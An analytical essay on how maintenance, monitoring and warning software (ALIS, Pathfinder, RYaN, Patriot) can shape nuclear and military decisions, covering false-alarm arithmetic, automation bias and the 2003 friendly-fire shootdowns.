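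Nobody knew how much flying time the whole fleet had lost because of ALIS. One base attributed 16,221 hours of grounding in a year, or 2% of possible flight hours, directly to ALIS problems. But the programme classified such cases as supply or maintenance problems, which hid how much of the grounding the software had caused. If a nuclear force recorded missiles taken out of service because of a false forecast simply as "in maintenance", its commanders would have the same difficulty finding the cause.

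The ALIS case has limits as a model for nuclear AI. The false signals that users described came mainly from faulty records, and no machine-learning forecast was involved. The Pentagon also intended ALIS to support operations from the start, so its role in clearing aircraft to fly was a design choice rather than function creep. The case does show that errors in a maintenance record become operational errors once a rule makes flying depend on that record. It also has some connection to nuclear forces, because some F-35As can carry nuclear bombs.

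It also shows how uncertain a military can be about whether it can manage without such software. The programme's chief said that the aircraft could fly for at least 30 days without ALIS (Fortune, 2016), but the auditors were unconvinced, noting that the system had no backup. In 2018 they recommended testing the aircraft without ALIS for extended periods. By December 2019 the Pentagon had still not worked out how long the aircraft could safely fly without it.

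### From ALIS to ODIN

The Pentagon began replacing ALIS in 2020 with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN), a cloud-based system. The programme first moved the existing ALIS software onto new hardware, according to Defense Daily's *F-35 Program and Lockheed Martin Starting Transition to Cloud-Based Logistics Program*. This could make the software faster but would not supply missing records. Delivery of the new software to squadrons slipped to 2025. The transition was still under way in February 2026, when Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35* described a $47.6 million order that included the transition.

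In April 2026 the Pentagon gave GAO auditors documents showing that it had set performance targets for ODIN and now measured the system's effect on the fleet's ability to fly missions. GAO closed its 2020 recommendations as implemented, twelve years after it had first asked for such performance measures. Its notes do not give a current rate of false grounding signals, so it is unclear whether squadrons receive fewer of them than in 2019.

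The fleet itself remains in poor condition. Defense News' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) covered the latest review, in which GAO (2026) counted 32 sustainment recommendations that the Pentagon had yet to act on. These figures are weak evidence about ODIN because other problems also ground aircraft. In 2019, for instance, GAO mainly blamed shortages of spare parts.

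The readiness data may also come to inform budgets. Airforce Technology's *US and Lockheed Martin set out 10-year framework for F-35 production* describes a proposal, not yet a contract, that includes analytics to link budget decisions directly to readiness outcomes. Its sponsors have been open about this, and there are good reasons to want it. But if availability figures influence budgets, people have a new motive to record an aircraft as available or unavailable, and anyone who uses those figures for planning would need to know that.

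### The case for better status data

People who want to use AI to improve force status records can reply that the existing records also contain errors. Staff who compile Minuteman III figures by hand from scattered systems can copy an old entry or miss a new one. F-35 users who tracked an aircraft's status in spreadsheets saw a risk of overlooking critical information. In the invented example, planners without a forecast would count all 400 missiles as available and unknowingly rely on eight faulty ones, whereas with the flags they would rely on about one faulty missile.

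Hidden faults could cause a nuclear strike to fail. McDonnell and colleagues argue that a failed strike would reveal both extreme hostility and weakness, and would give the intended victim a strong reason to attack before the next attempt succeeded. They expect predictive maintenance to reduce this risk by letting crews replace parts just before they fail, and to keep more weapons available by shortening repairs. They say its effect on leaders' decisions to escalate is uncertain.

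Better data could also give leaders more time. McDonnell and colleagues estimate that a country under attack by intercontinental missiles would have roughly 30 minutes to choose and carry out its immediate response, and that its forces would need 5 to 15 of those minutes to execute an order. If staff could assemble options faster, leaders could use the time saved to deliberate. An accurate report showing that most of the force is intact might also calm a leader, who would have less reason to fire early for fear of losing it. However, McDonnell and colleagues warn in the same study that if rival states all use AI to speed up their decisions, each could have less time.

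These arguments are convincing for verified status data, but much less so for unchecked forecasts. In the 400-missile example, a squadron that inspected all 27 flagged missiles before changing their status would remove the seven faulty ones from the plan and keep the 20 sound ones. It would get nearly all the benefit of the forecast, with a few days' delay and some unnecessary work.

Staff have time for that delay in peacetime, when they prepare most of the options. In a crisis they may not, and they could then identify the doubtful entries only if the status report separated forecasts from confirmed faults.

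## How monitoring tools become warning tools

Monitoring tools track other states' forces, so their output is harder to check than a forecast of equipment faults. It becomes even harder to check as it shifts from reporting what a sensor detected to inferring what another government is planning.

### From an anomaly to a prediction of intent

Suppose a monitoring tool flags four radar tracks as an anomaly because they are in a place with little traffic. It then classifies the tracks as bombers. Next it scores the threat by weighing the bombers' weapons, position and heading. Finally it predicts intent, and reports that they are probably on their way to attack.

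These four steps need different kinds of evidence. Aviation Week's *NORTHCOM Transitioning To Maven Data-Sharing Platform* reports that US and Canadian fighters intercepted two Chinese and two Russian bombers that had flown together into the air defence identification zone off Alaska. A pilot flying alongside can see that an aircraft is there and that it is a bomber. The threat score is partly a judgement, because it depends on what the bomber might be carrying. The pilot cannot see intent, and a patrol can look like the start of an attack until the bombers turn back. The other government may not have decided whether to attack, so there may be no intent for the software to detect.

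The Defense Innovation Unit now wants most of these steps in a single product. In its September 2026 request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, the unit sought software that would detect, classify and attribute threats, issue alerts with confidence scores, and look for "predictive threat behaviors" that human analysts cannot find. The alerts could go to an analyst, to a supervisor who can intervene, or into fully automated workflows, as Military Times also reported in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). The unit was looking for a prototype, so these are goals rather than existing capabilities.

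A confidence score can hide the move from one step to the next. An alert marked "90%" could mean that the object is very probably a missile, that the missile is probably heading for the United States, or that its launch is probably an attack. The unit also asked for transparent reasoning and a record of where the data came from, which would help a careful reader tell these meanings apart.

### Pathfinder

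NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches North American airspace, has used the Pathfinder system since at least 2021. According to Air Force Times' *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats* (2021), Pathfinder can combine data from more than 300 military, commercial and other government sensors into one picture. Operators had previously passed on much of this information by telephone, and some of it was never analysed. *US Air Force contracts Kinetica for NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder data fusion effort* (Host) reports that the system takes in raw radar data. Two senior NORAD officers quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote that it was finding "information buried in the data" and giving old sensors new life.

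NORAD tested Pathfinder on data from a past detection failure. In 2015 a man flew a gyrocopter, a very small rotor aircraft, into the centre of Washington, and no single sensor system recognised it. When developers ran the data through Pathfinder, the gyrocopter "was easily detected", according to General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander. This is reasonable evidence for the first step, but the developers knew there was a gyrocopter to find. VanHerck did not say how many birds, balloons and light aircraft the software would also have flagged that day.

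Mike Brown, who then directed the Defense Innovation Unit, said operators had about 12 minutes to decide whether they thought an attack was coming over North American airspace, and that Pathfinder had cut minutes off the time they needed. The gyrocopter test did not cover this kind of assessment. Mishra and Reiner later used Pathfinder as an example of machine learning that improves the data in nuclear early warning. Using Pathfinder for nuclear early warning need not be function creep, because NORAD has always been responsible for warning of attack and Pathfinder's designers may have had that purpose in mind from the beginning.

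After a 2021 experiment that linked several US commands, VanHerck also spoke of using AI to make "both current and predictive information available to commanders", according to an account from Air University, the US Air Force's education centre. Most of the detailed public claims about Pathfinder date from the same year. US Northern Command, which shares a commander with NORAD, has since begun moving to the Maven Smart System, an AI-driven platform that carries both targeting and monitoring data. It is unclear whether Maven will replace Pathfinder or draw on it.

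### Acting "left of launch"

Military planners use "left of launch" to describe anything they might do to stop a missile before it launches, because that period lies to the left of the launch on a timeline. VanHerck described the mildest version in GovCIO Media's *AI helps USNORTHCOM mission with rapid distribution of data*. If fused data gave leaders earlier notice that bombers or submarines were preparing to launch, they could call the other side, make public statements or move troops to deter the launch.

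The harsher versions of "left of launch" missile defence include cyberattacks, sabotage and air strikes on launchers. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a critical account, traces the term's first public use to a 2014 memo between the heads of the US Army and Navy, who wanted a more affordable approach. A 2019 Pentagon review grouped attacks on an enemy's missiles with interceptors and the hardening of potential targets. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, argued that this amounted to a first-strike capability. More recently, the general in charge of Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, said left-of-launch counterattacks would be a core part of it. Russia and China objected in a joint statement that the project encourages the development of weapons for such attacks.

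The New Republic argues that AI is increasingly entering the systems that would predict a launch. Its evidence is largely job advertisements, contracts and company statements, which document interest and spending better than any working system. The article's most specific figure is for Rhombus Power, which has a US Air Force contract for strategic decision software. The company's product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate.

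A success rate of 78% means about 19 wrong predictions a day, and it does not measure how well the product predicted rare events. Software that predicted "no attack" every day would almost always be right, but it would be useless for warning.

Warnings issued before a launch also lack the checks available to ordinary early warning. A launch detector senses the heat of a rocket engine, but a left-of-launch tool has to report before any launch, so it depends on predicting intent. If leaders then destroy the launcher, nobody will learn whether the prediction was right.

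### What an alarm is worth

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how far an alarm should change someone's estimate that an attack is under way. In its simplest form it says:

*odds of attack after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)*

A hypothetical tool detects 99% of attacks and raises one false alarm in every 10,000 days without an attack. If the chance of an attack in normal times is one in a million on any given day, a million days would include, on average, one attack, which the tool would almost certainly catch, and about 100 false alarms. An alarm would therefore have roughly a 1% chance of being real.

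| Situation | Chance of attack that day, before the alarm | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 days | about 1% |
| Crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 days | about 91% |
| Crisis, with more false alarms | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 days | about 50% |

The first row is a good result for a monitoring tool. Staff would investigate a false alarm about once in 27 years, and they would have good reason to doubt it. If officials then adopt the same tool for warning in a crisis, the conditions will be those of the second or third row, where the same alarm could persuade a leader that an attack has begun.

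The third row is plausible because a crisis changes what the sensors detect. The other side may disperse its missiles, put more bombers in the air and jam radars, and software trained on normal activity will flag much of this as abnormal. If false alarms become ten times as common, the chance that an alarm is real falls from 91% to about 50%.

Peacetime monitoring cannot settle which row applies. No warning system has ever been tested in a real nuclear attack on its home country, so engineers must estimate the 99% from simulations. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, adds that little data from nuclear crises exists, and that a system trained on other crises is more likely to miss or misread the signals. How likely an attack was before the alarm sounded is a political judgement. If one adviser puts it at one in 1,000 and another at one in 10,000, the first should be 91%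 confident that the alarm is real and the second about 50%.

Even the false-alarm rate in normal times is hard to establish. If a tool ran for ten years without a false alarm, a statistician could say with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below about one in 1,200 days. If the rate were at that limit, an alarm in the crisis would be about 55% likely to be real. Ten years without a false alarm is therefore too short a record to show whether an alarm is probably real or only slightly more likely to be real than false.

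### The training tape of November 1979

A second sensor can make an alarm much more convincing. If two tools with the invented figures for normal times both raised an alarm and their errors were independent, the chance of a real attack would rise from about 1% to about 99%. If both took their data from the same faulty source, the chance would stay near 1%, because the second alarm would add no information.

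In November 1979, a training tape loaded into a live NORAD computer produced a false alarm of attack. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin calls the loading inexplicable and argues that an AI assigned to combine all early-warning data would almost certainly have judged the attack real. A realistic training tape contains everything the sensors would report in an actual attack, so the simulated readings would all have agreed, and someone had to look beyond the sensor data to recognise the error.

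Lin's conclusion depends on where the AI gets its data. If it reads only the computer that holds the tape, he is right, and adding simulated sensors would only make it more confident. If it also has separate connections to the radars and satellites, it could detect that they are reporting nothing. The number of sensors a system combines, such as Pathfinder's 300, is therefore a poor guide to how many independent checks it provides.

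Modern testing could recreate the problem. The Defense Innovation Unit listed features that would help a bidder, including the ability to generate or use synthetic data to evaluate threat scenarios. Engineers need synthetic data because they have no data from real attacks, but they have to keep it out of live warning systems or label it so clearly that neither people nor software can mistake it for real data.

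### RYaN and the war scare of 1983

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union combined a computer model with a worldwide search for signs of a US nuclear attack. The programme was called RYaN, or VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Much of what is publicly known about the computer comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review that the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wrote for the White House and that the US government partly declassified in 2015.

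The KGB, the main Soviet intelligence and security service, developed the model in the mid-1970s to measure changes in the balance of power. It reportedly told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess that balance without such a model. The model went into service in 1979 with a database of 40,000 weighted elements. These were reportedly the military, political and economic factors that Soviet officials thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied classified figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves.

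The model scored the Soviet Union's combined power relative to that of the United States, which was fixed at 100. Soviet experts thought a score of 60 would keep their country safe from a US first strike, but preferred 70 to leave a margin of safety. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. According to a partly censored passage, a pre-emptive Soviet attack would follow within weeks.

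The Politburo is said to have received monthly reports based on the model. The board thought that a seemingly scientific number might have appealed to Soviet leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers. But it found no evidence that the model was connected to any military plan, and it could not tell how much the scores affected the Politburo's thinking.

The model measured strength, and the KGB's analysts predicted intent themselves, assuming that the United States might attack if it ever achieved decisive superiority. A stagnant Soviet economy could therefore increase the apparent danger of an American attack, even if American plans had not changed.

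In May 1981 the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, told his officers that the new US administration was preparing for war. The KGB then made the search for attack preparations its highest priority. Andropov himself ordered this expansion from measurement to warning, so it was more a deliberate decision than function creep, but it was hasty. The unit responsible had to finish its first instructions by November, although its staff asked for more time, and some officers abroad thought the resulting questions were poor. A 1997 CIA monograph attributes part of the Soviet anxiety to memories of Germany's surprise attack in 1941. It also says the KGB abandoned its usual caution in collecting this intelligence and relied heavily on East German services.

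The indicators ranged from NATO war plans and the US president's airborne command post to flows of gold on Wall Street and the movement of jewellery and rare paintings. KGB officers in London had to watch banks, post offices and slaughterhouses. From February 1983, KGB stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing.

Many of these signs are almost as common in peacetime as they would be before a war, so under Bayes' rule each should carry little weight. If newspapers report a blood-donor campaign in 90% of ordinary weeks and 99% of weeks before a war, such a report should raise the odds of war by a factor of only 1.1. But if analysts collected 50 signs of this kind and treated them as independent, their estimate of the odds would rise more than a hundredfold. The signs would probably not be independent, because a single cause, such as a newspaper's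 interest in nuclear war, could produce many of them.

The London station sent alarming reports even though its political officers did not expect a surprise attack. In 1983 two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken, and some officers felt that the station was partly to blame for sending Moscow what it wanted. In March 1984 the station took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and cabled it to Moscow as a top-priority report "of strategic importance". The same month, headquarters praised its report on a local blood-donor campaign. The board called this a self-reinforcing cycle, in which worried leaders demanded more reports, which worried them further. The March examples came after the most dangerous days of the scare, but the 1983 complaints suggest that the cycle had already begun.

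In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in releasing nuclear weapons. That year it tested new procedures and simulated moving forces from normal readiness to general alert. Soviet planners had long expected that a real attack might begin under cover of an exercise. KGB headquarters told its stations in Western Europe to check for preparations for an attack. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. The alert ended by 11 November. The US officers in charge of the exercise had seen evidence of unusual Soviet activity but did nothing in response. The board concluded that they had made the right decision, but by instinct.

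Historians and intelligence officials have disagreed about how frightened Soviet leaders were. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, describes a December 1983 CIA analysis that said Moscow was "playing up" the danger and did not expect a confrontation soon. The 1997 CIA monograph says the Kremlin exploited the scare at home. The board concluded in 1990 that some leaders' fear was genuine, though it could not measure its depth. Leaders can publicly exaggerate a danger they also believe in, so the evidence is consistent with a real scare that the government also found useful.

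The board also criticised US analysts for confidently dismissing the Soviet fear in 1984. It recommended that they give each plausible explanation a rough probability and separately estimate the harm of wrongly rejecting it. An AI threat score that is only a single probability leaves out the estimate of harm.

### Unlabelled AI in conventional intelligence

Shanahan expects AI to influence nuclear decisions through neighbouring systems such as conventional weapons, surveillance sensors and information networks, even if a state carefully controls AI in nuclear command. Leaders may not know that AI has shaped their understanding of events.

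Suppose image-recognition software counts missile launchers for analysts following a conventional war. It mistakes fuel trucks for launchers, and an analyst reports "increased launcher activity". A regional headquarters summarises several such reports and concludes that the adversary is dispersing its missiles. Nuclear planners receive this conclusion together with a warning from another tool that used the same satellite images. The planners appear to have two sources, but the same mistake produced both. The KGB's London cables to Moscow had a similar defect: they did not name their sources, so a newspaper article could look like secret intelligence.

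Shanahan also warns that small errors can grow as they pass between AI models, and that an adversary could insert fabricated audio or video. He wants governments to map how AI in conventional systems could affect nuclear decisions, and to share the results with senior leaders. The mapping has to begin early because a crisis may leave no time to ask how AI shaped an assessment. The disclosure he wants for generative AI would help with the same problem.

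Shanahan is arguing about a future risk and cites no case in which it has happened. Human analysts also make mistakes that summaries hide, and he concedes that some of the effects may differ little from those before AI. One difference is that many analysts may use the same model. If it misreads a photograph, they are likely to repeat its mistake, whereas people who examined the photograph independently might make different ones.

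### More time and fewer false alarms

Supporters of AI in early warning reply that better sensing could make nuclear war less likely. Messmer thinks that faster and more thorough analysis could give leaders more time to decide and calm a crisis. Shanahan himself lists better early warning and more consistent tracking among the possible stabilising uses of AI, although he expects the risks of faster decisions to outweigh the benefits.

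Some proposed uses are meant to reduce false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. AI could also compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor.

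If such software reduced false alarms in the invented example to one in 100,000 days, staff would face one about every 270 years instead of every 27. An alarm would be about 9% likely to be real in normal times and 99% likely in a crisis, provided that the false-alarm rate stayed that low during the crisis. These benefits are credible because they come from detection and classification, which engineers can test against the many peacetime missile tests and space launches. Agahi accepts that deciding whether a launch is a genuine threat requires political and military context that AI may lack.

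AI might sometimes also reduce fears about an adversary's intentions. Rhombus officials say their software helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that others could have mistaken for nuclear escalation. This is the company's own account, but leaders who wrongly expect an attack do need evidence that none is coming.

The minutes that Brown said Pathfinder saves could go to checking a warning or to acting on it sooner. Whether better sensing gives leaders more time also depends on the adversary's weapons. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union added radars and satellites that increased its warning of US intercontinental missiles from about 13 minutes to about 30. Then NATO began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners calculated that they would have only about eight minutes' warning of a first strike on Moscow.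 They thought the Pershing II had a range of 2,500 kilometres, but its actual range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from the planned bases.

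## How operators come to depend on machine advice

A tool can gain influence over launch decisions just by being right so often that people stop checking it, even if its code, its uses and the people who read its output stay the same.

In the invented missile wing, this could happen over several years. At first, mechanics inspect every missile that the forecasting software flags and keep up their routine inspections of the rest. Most of the flags are false, as in the earlier example of 400 missiles, so mechanics learn to doubt them. But nearly all the unflagged missiles are sound too, so the routine inspections find almost nothing and the squadron drops them. A few years later the Air Force cuts the inspectors' posts, and new mechanics never learn to find a guidance fault without a forecast. Under the written procedure, they can still overrule the software, but they have no inspection results,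 experienced colleagues or skills of their own to base that decision on.

Operators who could object to a machine's recommendation may have reasons not to. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, point out that an operator who overrides a recommendation takes the blame if the override goes wrong, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the AI. They also doubt that faster launch detection would give leaders more time, because someone has to check the detection, and that takes longer when the system is opaque. If a government had already planned to use the minutes it expected to save for something else, its leaders would have no time left to refuse the advice.

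Staff cuts could also affect early warning. In 1983 the Soviet warning system reported a US missile attack, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the possibility that a state that fully trusted a warning algorithm would employ fewer such officers, or that the remaining officers would be less likely to suspect an error. It also gives reasons to doubt this, namely that militaries test their systems strictly and leaders want to keep control over escalation.

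### Practical drift and the Black Hawk shootdown

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a former US Army officer who studies organisations, coined the term "practical drift" for the way local practice slowly departs from written procedure. He was studying the accident of 14 April 1994, when two US F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard.

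The written rules required fighters to sweep the area before any other aircraft entered it. In practice, the helicopters often went in first, and their crews stayed on a different radio frequency from the fighters. The F-15 pilots expected to find no friendly aircraft there and mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters. The crew of a US radar plane controlling the area did not intervene.

In Snook's explanation, planners write rules for a whole operation. For months at a time the units hardly depend on one another, so each adapts the rules to its own work, usually without harm. When the units later do depend on one another, each assumes that the others are following the written rules.

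Snook was writing about procedures rather than AI, but the missile wing could drift in the same way. If mechanics began confirming forecasts on a screen instead of inspecting the missiles, headquarters staff who knew only the written rule would still assume the missiles had been inspected. The mechanics might do this because they were busy, even if they had no particular faith in the software.

### Experiments on automation bias

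Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight. It leads to errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine raised no alert, and errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it.

The best-known early experiment compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, found that people without the aid outperformed those who had a very reliable but imperfect one. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), half of the 80 student volunteers had the aid, and those who relied only on their instruments had a far better response rate.

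*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report on the same kind of comparison, attributes the omission errors to the presence of the aid rather than to general complacency. It also found that the aid modestly improved performance on events it handled correctly. An aid can therefore help people with ordinary cases while making them worse at catching its mistakes.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a preprint of an article published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied the same question using a military task. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each participant saw ten aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied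 whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. However, much of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was often sensible. These figures measure how willing people were to defer to AI, which is only part of automation bias.

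*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the closest evidence about soldiers. In May 2025 the researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the trials counted, against 9.0% for the public. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

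This result suggests that military training can reduce automation bias, although the experiment could not show that training was the cause. The groups also differed in skill. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, about what they would get by guessing between two answers. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, and a statistical adjustment may not completely remove the effect of this difference in skill.

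Cadets paid more attention than the public to what they were told about testing. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the public's two rates were almost the same. This attention is usually a strength, but it could mislead officers once a tool has taken on a new function. The missile software could truthfully be labeled "extensively tested" when it reached planners, even though all the tests had been about repairs.

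Neither of the aircraft experiments could show whether trust grows with experience. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, and because the researchers randomised the quality of the advice, no adviser could build up a good record. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, provides better evidence. It found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

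The volunteers also had no commander to answer to and no lives at stake, which could bias the results in either direction. Time pressure in a crisis could make officers more likely to accept advice, but people also tend to become more wary of algorithms as the stakes rise. The cadets had not yet served as officers, and none of the subjects was maintaining or planning for nuclear weapons.

### Slow work and the loss of skill

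Maintenance staff usually have hours or days to review a forecast, so their work resembles a safety inspector's more than a pilot's. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) reviewed the evidence as it applies to civilian nuclear regulation, where a single review can last months. He thinks that time, written reasoning and several layers of review help keep people from accepting advice too hastily. But a long process also gives people time to form habits. He describes "learned carelessness", in which people using an aid that is right 95% of the time learn that checking is usually unnecessary.

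The most precise figures in Stein's review come from medicine. In a randomised study with written cases, accurate AI advice raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased system explained its advice, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. These clinicians were experts working without the time pressure of a clinic, so they are a better comparison for missile engineers than students in a flight simulator are.

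Adding a second reviewer may not solve the problem. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing irregularities the automation had failed to flag. People made fewer errors when they felt personally accountable, but following a procedure did not give the same protection. What they are accountable for presumably matters too, since a squadron that questions its mechanics only when they override the software will encourage the silence that Amoroso and colleagues describe.

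People's statements about their own caution are a poor guide to their behaviour. In one research programme that Stein reviewed, pilots said a false automated alert would not lead them to shut down an engine, but then shut one down in response to such an alert in a simulator. Surveys in which military respondents support careful oversight of AI, including work by Paul Lushenko that Kahn and colleagues cite, should therefore carry less weight than experiments that record what people do.

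There is less evidence on skill loss than on automation bias. Stein expects staff who leave routine checks to AI to lose the ability to judge its failures, but he acknowledges that AI-assisted nuclear review is too new to have produced much direct evidence. In a 2025 paper, SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, listed operator deskilling among the problems that could lead militaries to misidentify threats, but did not measure it. The expectation is reasonable because people forget skills they don't practise, though how quickly this would happen in a missile squadron is unknown.

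### Why a better machine may not reduce undetected errors

The combined effect of the machine and its reviewers can be calculated:

*undetected error = machine error × share of errors that reviewers miss*

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a new forecasting tool is wrong 5% of the time, and careful reviewers miss 20% of its errors. Engineers then cut its error rate to 1%, but reviewers come to trust the tool and miss 90% of its errors.

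| Situation | Machine error | Share missed by reviewers | Undetected error | Undetected errors in 10,000 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tool, careful reviewers | 5% | 20% | 1.0% | 100 |
| Improved tool, trusting reviewers | 1% | 90% | 0.9% | 90 |
| Tool worsens, reviewers still trust it | 5% | 90% | 4.5% | 450 |

The tool has become five times more accurate, but undetected error has barely changed. An engineer who measured only the tool's accuracy would report a great success. The squadron is no worse off than before, and it has saved money if it needs fewer reviewers.

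The third row shows the risk that came with the saving. Suppose the missiles' parts age in a way that the training data did not cover, and the tool's error rate returns to 5%. These reviewers would let through 450 errors in 10,000 forecasts, compared with 100 if they had stayed careful. Commanders could order them to be vigilant again, but reviewers who have lost the skill, or never had it, could not immediately catch errors at the earlier rate.

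A squadron would also struggle to find out which row it was in. To estimate how many errors its reviewers miss, it needs another way of finding those errors, and the first thing it dropped was the routine inspections that could have revealed them.

### Patriot from air defence to missile defence

Reliance on automation in the US Army's Patriot system contributed to deaths. The Army developed the concept in 1961, and CSIS's *Patriot* describes the original system as an anti-aircraft weapon. Much of the later history comes from *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years.

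Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the automatic mode's engagement logic came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting the opening salvo of a nuclear war at very high altitude. Patriot worked lower down, in airspace where friendly aircraft also flew and identification was harder. The Army fielded Patriot in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use automatic mode.

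From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to control each step. Crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no crew hit one. According to Hawley, the Army came home overconfident in the automatic mode, then used less experienced crews and trained them less. In 1992 he wrote an unpublished paper warning of the dangers.

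The upgrade openly expanded Patriot's role, but the Army's trust in the system grew with much less scrutiny. A few weeks of use against Scuds could show that automatic mode helped in missile defence, but not that the software could reliably tell a missile from a friendly aircraft in a crowded sky.

### The shootdowns of 2003

Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in March and April 2003, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. In two of them, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. In the third, a US fighter pilot attacked a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy system.

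The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, but the rules allowed crews to fire at such missiles in self-defense.

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before each launch, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered crews to bring their launchers to ready. The director meant only to prepare for an engagement, but in automatic mode a ready launcher would fire. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, and its seeker locked on to the F-18.

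In the unclassified summary of its report, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, identified three shortfalls. The last column of the table covers what crews could have done about each if they had been more sceptical.

| Shortfall | The Board's finding | Would more doubt have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Mode IV, the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft, performed very poorly, as it had in training | Only partly, because crews would still have lacked a reliable answer |
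| Shared information | Patriot units had weak links to other air defence systems and sometimes to their own headquarters | Only partly, because crews had few other sources to consult |
| Operating philosophy | The protocol was largely automatic, and the Army trained operators to trust the software | Yes, if crews also had the skill and the controls to intervene |

The first two shortfalls were equipment and network faults, which changes in operators' thinking would not have fixed. The third involved both software design and operators' reliance on the system. The Board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes, so nobody can say how much automation bias contributed.

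The F-18 case is an imperfect example of automation bias because commanders had just tried to rely less on the system. Their improvised safeguard failed when the tactical director either did not know or forgot what automatic mode would do. The crew accepted a false track as real, but poor understanding of the system contributed to the accident as much as trust in it did.

Hawley gives more weight to reliance and training than the Board does. He had warned the Army eleven years earlier, so he has a stake in that interpretation, but the Board's finding about training supports it. He also disagreed with an Army inquiry's recommendation to reprimand the tactical director, because he thought the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", regardless of the rules on human control.

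The Board's figures help explain how a system with a good record could fail in this way. Crews engaged nine ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The roughly 60 Patriot units in the field may have had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could cause an accident. Hawley notes that two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. The software could thus have correctly identified nearly every aircraft it observed and still been wrong in almost a fifth of the engagements.

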